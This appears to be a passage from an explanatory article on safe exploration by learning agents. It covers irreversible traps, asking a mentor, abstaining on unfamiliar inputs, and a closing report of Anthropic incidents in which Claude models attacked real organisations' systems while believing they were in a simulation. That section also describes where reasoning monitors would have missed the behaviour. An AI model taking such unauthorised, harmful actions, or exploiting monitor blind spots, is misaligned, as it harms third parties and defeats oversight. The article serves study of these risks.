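In a test of the algorithm, a simulated rover explored a 2-by-1-kilometre area of Mars for 15,000 steps. Without the safety limit, the rover soon got stuck in a crater. When the limit required a 98% chance of return, the rover reduced the uncertainty in its map by more than twice as much as it did without the limit, and at 70% by about 11 times as much. Using the average environment without the penalty worked as badly as ignoring safety.

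The chance of return depends on the agent's belief, which in this test came from satellite height measurements. If the agent assigns no probability to soft sand, the guarantee does not cover it. Being able to return also prevents only some harms, since the delivery robot could injure the dog and still drive home.

### Why trying everything is fatal

An agent that explores only where it can return may never find the best policy. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, studied agents that are certain to behave optimally in the end. Such an agent has one life without resets, and it cannot rule out any computable environment, meaning any that a computer program could simulate. It is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every such environment $\nu$,

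$$V_\nu^*(h_{<t}) - V_\nu^\pi(h_{<t}) \to 0 \quad \text{with probability 1.}$$

Here $h_{<t}$ is everything that happened before step $t$, $V_\nu^\pi$ is the agent's expected future reward, scaled between 0 and 1, and $V_\nu^*$ is the best achievable from the same point. This standard is low in one respect, because an agent stuck in a trap meets it if it can do no better from there.

The theorem also assumes "No Heaven", meaning that the agent's future reward in the real environment does not approach the maximum. Under these conditions, any given event either happens or becomes inaccessible, with probability 1. An event is inaccessible if the agent eventually stops getting recognisable opportunities to cause it with at least some fixed probability. If the event is the agent's destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or unable to reach any state that would destroy it. Cohen and colleagues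 call the latter incapacitation, because an agent in the real world would have to lose much of its freedom to act before it could no longer destroy itself.

The proof starts with an agent that keeps passing a certain door but at some point stops opening it for good. A second environment is identical to the real one until the agent opens the door once more, after which every reward is the maximum. Nothing the agent has seen distinguishes the two. In the second environment, the best possible value at the door is 1, but the agent keeps walking past and gets less, so it is not optimal there, which contradicts the definition. The agent must therefore keep trying everything forever. If each try has at least a 1% chance of destroying it, its chance of surviving 500 tries is below 0.7% and approaches zero as the tries continue.

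The theorem doesn't specify when the disaster will happen, and a designer can avoid its conclusion by requiring less than eventual optimality. Cohen and colleagues point out that an ideal Bayesian agent may stop exploring once the likely gain no longer justifies the risk. Pretraining offers another way to avoid the conclusion, because it lets the agent rule out environments in advance. An agent that is sure no door leads to endless reward has no reason to open them all. But if it wrongly ruled out the live environment, it may miss the best policy or walk through a dangerous door that it believes is safe.

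### Asking a mentor

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) reduces the difficulty to a "Heaven or Hell" problem. One of two actions leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent has no way to tell which is which. No learning rule can solve this by trial and error, but asking a mentor who knows the answer does solve it, because the agent learns about an action without taking it.

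Cohen and colleagues built an agent, Mentee, that leaves exploration to a mentor. The more information it expects to gain from watching, the more likely it is to hand over control. They prove that Mentee eventually earns at least as much reward as its mentor, and that the probability of it handing over control falls to zero because its initial beliefs leave only a finite amount of information to gain. The proof assumes that those beliefs assign some probability to the true environment and to the mentor's actual policy.

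In a 10-by-10 simulated grid with permanent traps, Mentee handed control to its mentor on about 6.7% of steps. It earned more reward on average than three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. It also did better than its mentor, which avoided traps but otherwise moved at random. But the safety applies only to Mentee's exploration. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the agent could still destroy itself while following its own plan if it generalises badly from what it has seen.

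#### When occasional questions are not enough

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024), an agent sees an input $x_t$ in each of $T$ rounds and either acts or asks a mentor for help. The payoff $\mu_t(x_t, y_t)$ is the probability that action $y_t$ avoids catastrophe in that round, so the chance of surviving all the rounds is the product of the payoffs. Regret is the mentor's chance of surviving all the rounds minus the agent's. The goal is for regret to approach zero as $T$ grows, while the agent asks for help in a shrinking share of rounds.

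To learn anything from earlier answers, the agent needs similar situations to call for similar actions. If $\pi^m$ is the mentor's policy, the paper assumes that

$$\big|\mu_t(x, \pi^m(x)) - \mu_t(x, \pi^m(x'))\big| \le L\,\|x - x'\|.$$

In words, using the mentor's answer for $x'$ in situation $x$ adds a risk of at most $L$ times the distance between them.

Being able to ask a mentor for help is not enough to make an agent safe. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the agent asks in a shrinking share of rounds, its worst-case regret approaches 1. In that worst case, the mentor is perfectly safe and the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. To prove this, they divide the possible inputs into many sections and toss a coin in each to decide which of two actions is safe. The other action is as dangerous as their assumption allows. There are more sections than questions, so the agent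 has to guess in most of them.

For example, suppose there are a million rounds, 10,000 sections and 1,000 questions, with $L = 1$ and inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1. Each wrong guess has only about a 1 in 40,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, but the agent guesses wrong in about 450,000 rounds. Its chance of avoiding a catastrophe in all million rounds is roughly 1 in 75,000.

#### When asking works

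The problem becomes solvable if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn. One measure of simplicity is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs on which the policies in the class can produce every combination of two actions. In the impossibility proof, the VC dimension grows with the number of sections. The theorem that proves the problem solvable requires either a finite VC dimension and a limit on how heavily the inputs can concentrate on particular points, or a finite Littlestone dimension, a stricter measure that works even if an adversary chooses every input.

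The algorithm asks for two reasons:

- It asks at random in a small share of rounds and gives less weight to candidate policies that disagree with the mentor. This limits the number of mistakes.
- It asks whenever the current input is far from every stored example in which the mentor chose the action it is about to take. This limits the danger of each mistake.

If $n$ numbers describe each input, then over $T$ rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms, regret is at most about $T^{-1/(2n+1)}$ and the number of questions is at most about $T^{(4n+1)/(4n+2)}$. For a million rounds with $n = 1$, these bounds are 0.01 and 100,000. With $n = 10$, they are about 0.5 and 720,000. A robot's sensors produce far more than ten numbers, so the theorem proves that learning is possible but does not make it practical.

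In the 2025 paper, Plaut and colleagues extend the result to environments with no resets and infinitely many states, where the agent's actions affect which states it reaches later. The agent's average shortfall in reward relative to the mentor falls to zero, and so does the rate at which it asks for help. The result carries over because the agent never observes rewards, so its behaviour simultaneously meets the bound for every payoff function that satisfies the similarity assumption, including functions that depend on where each action leads.

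For the same reason, a faulty cost sensor cannot mislead such an agent. The mentor has to recognise the danger instead, and a person watching through the robot's camera might also miss the dog's lead. These models also assume that the mentor answers before the agent has to act, but there is no time to wait for an answer when a car is already skidding.

### Pausing without a mentor

Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, study an agent that cannot ask for help but can always abstain. It starts with a pretrained policy that works well on familiar inputs. In each round, it either abstains and receives a reward of 0, or commits to the policy and receives a reward that is at most 1 but can be arbitrarily negative. The distance $\|x\|$ measures how unfamiliar an input is, and the reward for committing changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance.

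Some caution is provably necessary. If very unfamiliar inputs are common enough for the average distance to be infinite, an agent that always commits in the first round can have infinite expected regret. But caution is not always enough. Suppose every input lies at distance $T$, and committing either always earns 1 or always loses $LT - 1$. One trial would reveal which, but it could lose as much as the agent could hope to earn in the whole deployment. An agent that never tries could miss $T$ in reward. Either way, the average regret per round does not fall to zero.

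Their algorithm abstains whenever an input is farther than about $\ln T$ from the familiar centre. It divides the region inside into small cubes and commits in each one until the results show that committing there is harmful. Its regret is at most of order

$$T^{\frac{n+1}{n+2}}(\ln T)^{n+1} + T\,\mathbb{P}\big(\|x\| \ge \ln T\big),$$

if we treat $L$ and the amount of noise as constants. The first term is the cost of learning inside the region, and the second is the reward lost by abstaining outside it. With $n = 1$ and a million rounds, the first term is about 1.9 million before constants. An agent that always abstained would lose at most 1 million, so the bound becomes informative only in longer deployments.

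The trusted region also grows with the length of the deployment, because more rounds can make up for a larger loss. This assumption suits a trader better than a car, and Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that errors in their model are irreparable only for a fixed number of rounds. Abstaining must also be safe, which it is not for a car merging onto a motorway. In the staircase example, an open stairwell may look like a familiar corridor to the robot's sensors.

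Failures fell sharply once Hu's classifier rejected the encounters in which the car's beliefs seemed unreliable, which is some experimental evidence for pausing. But the tests involved only pedestrians and Segway riders, both already in the car's model, so they do not show whether the classifier would detect something new.

### Mistaking deployment for simulation

Caution in deployment also depends on the agent knowing that it has left the simulator. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes four cases in which its Claude language models broke into real organisations' computer systems during security tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) covers a separate case,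 reported by the UK AI Security Institute in August, in which the testers had deliberately given a model internet access.

Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept referring to the internet as simulated. After further analysis, it concluded that their reasoning was biased towards that belief and that they had acted recklessly. In the most serious case, the model repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation despite clear evidence that it was not. Other copies of the model, shown the same evidence without the earlier context, were much more likely to recognise that the environment was real. When researchers reran parts of the episode with stronger hints, the model acknowledged possible real harm more often but mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

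The models made different mistakes. One recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise covered it. Another tested whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was a complete replica. It stopped the attack once it realised its mistake, but in most reruns it continued.

These incidents show how an agent can fail to apply the stricter rules of deployment, but they don't test meta-training, because they don't compare agents with and without varied simulated training. Even if an agent sincerely believed it was in a simulation, that would have been a poor excuse for acting, because an agent that is 95% sure still accepts a 5% chance of doing real harm.

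The incidents also show that a model can fail rarely overall but often under particular conditions. Anthropic found the first three in a review of 141,006 test runs. When it rebuilt the conditions of the most serious one, the same model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Anthropic's earlier tests had never combined a task that had no permitted solution with mixed evidence about whether the environment was real.

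Monitors outside the agent might have helped. Anthropic found that its new live monitors, which can block actions, reliably caught this kind of behaviour. Separate monitors that read the models' written reasoning afterwards would have missed the most serious case, because that reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated.

Two newer models took harmful actions in about 30% of the rebuilt tests, and only after writing that the environment was simulated. They were right about this, so the results do not show what they would do on a real system.
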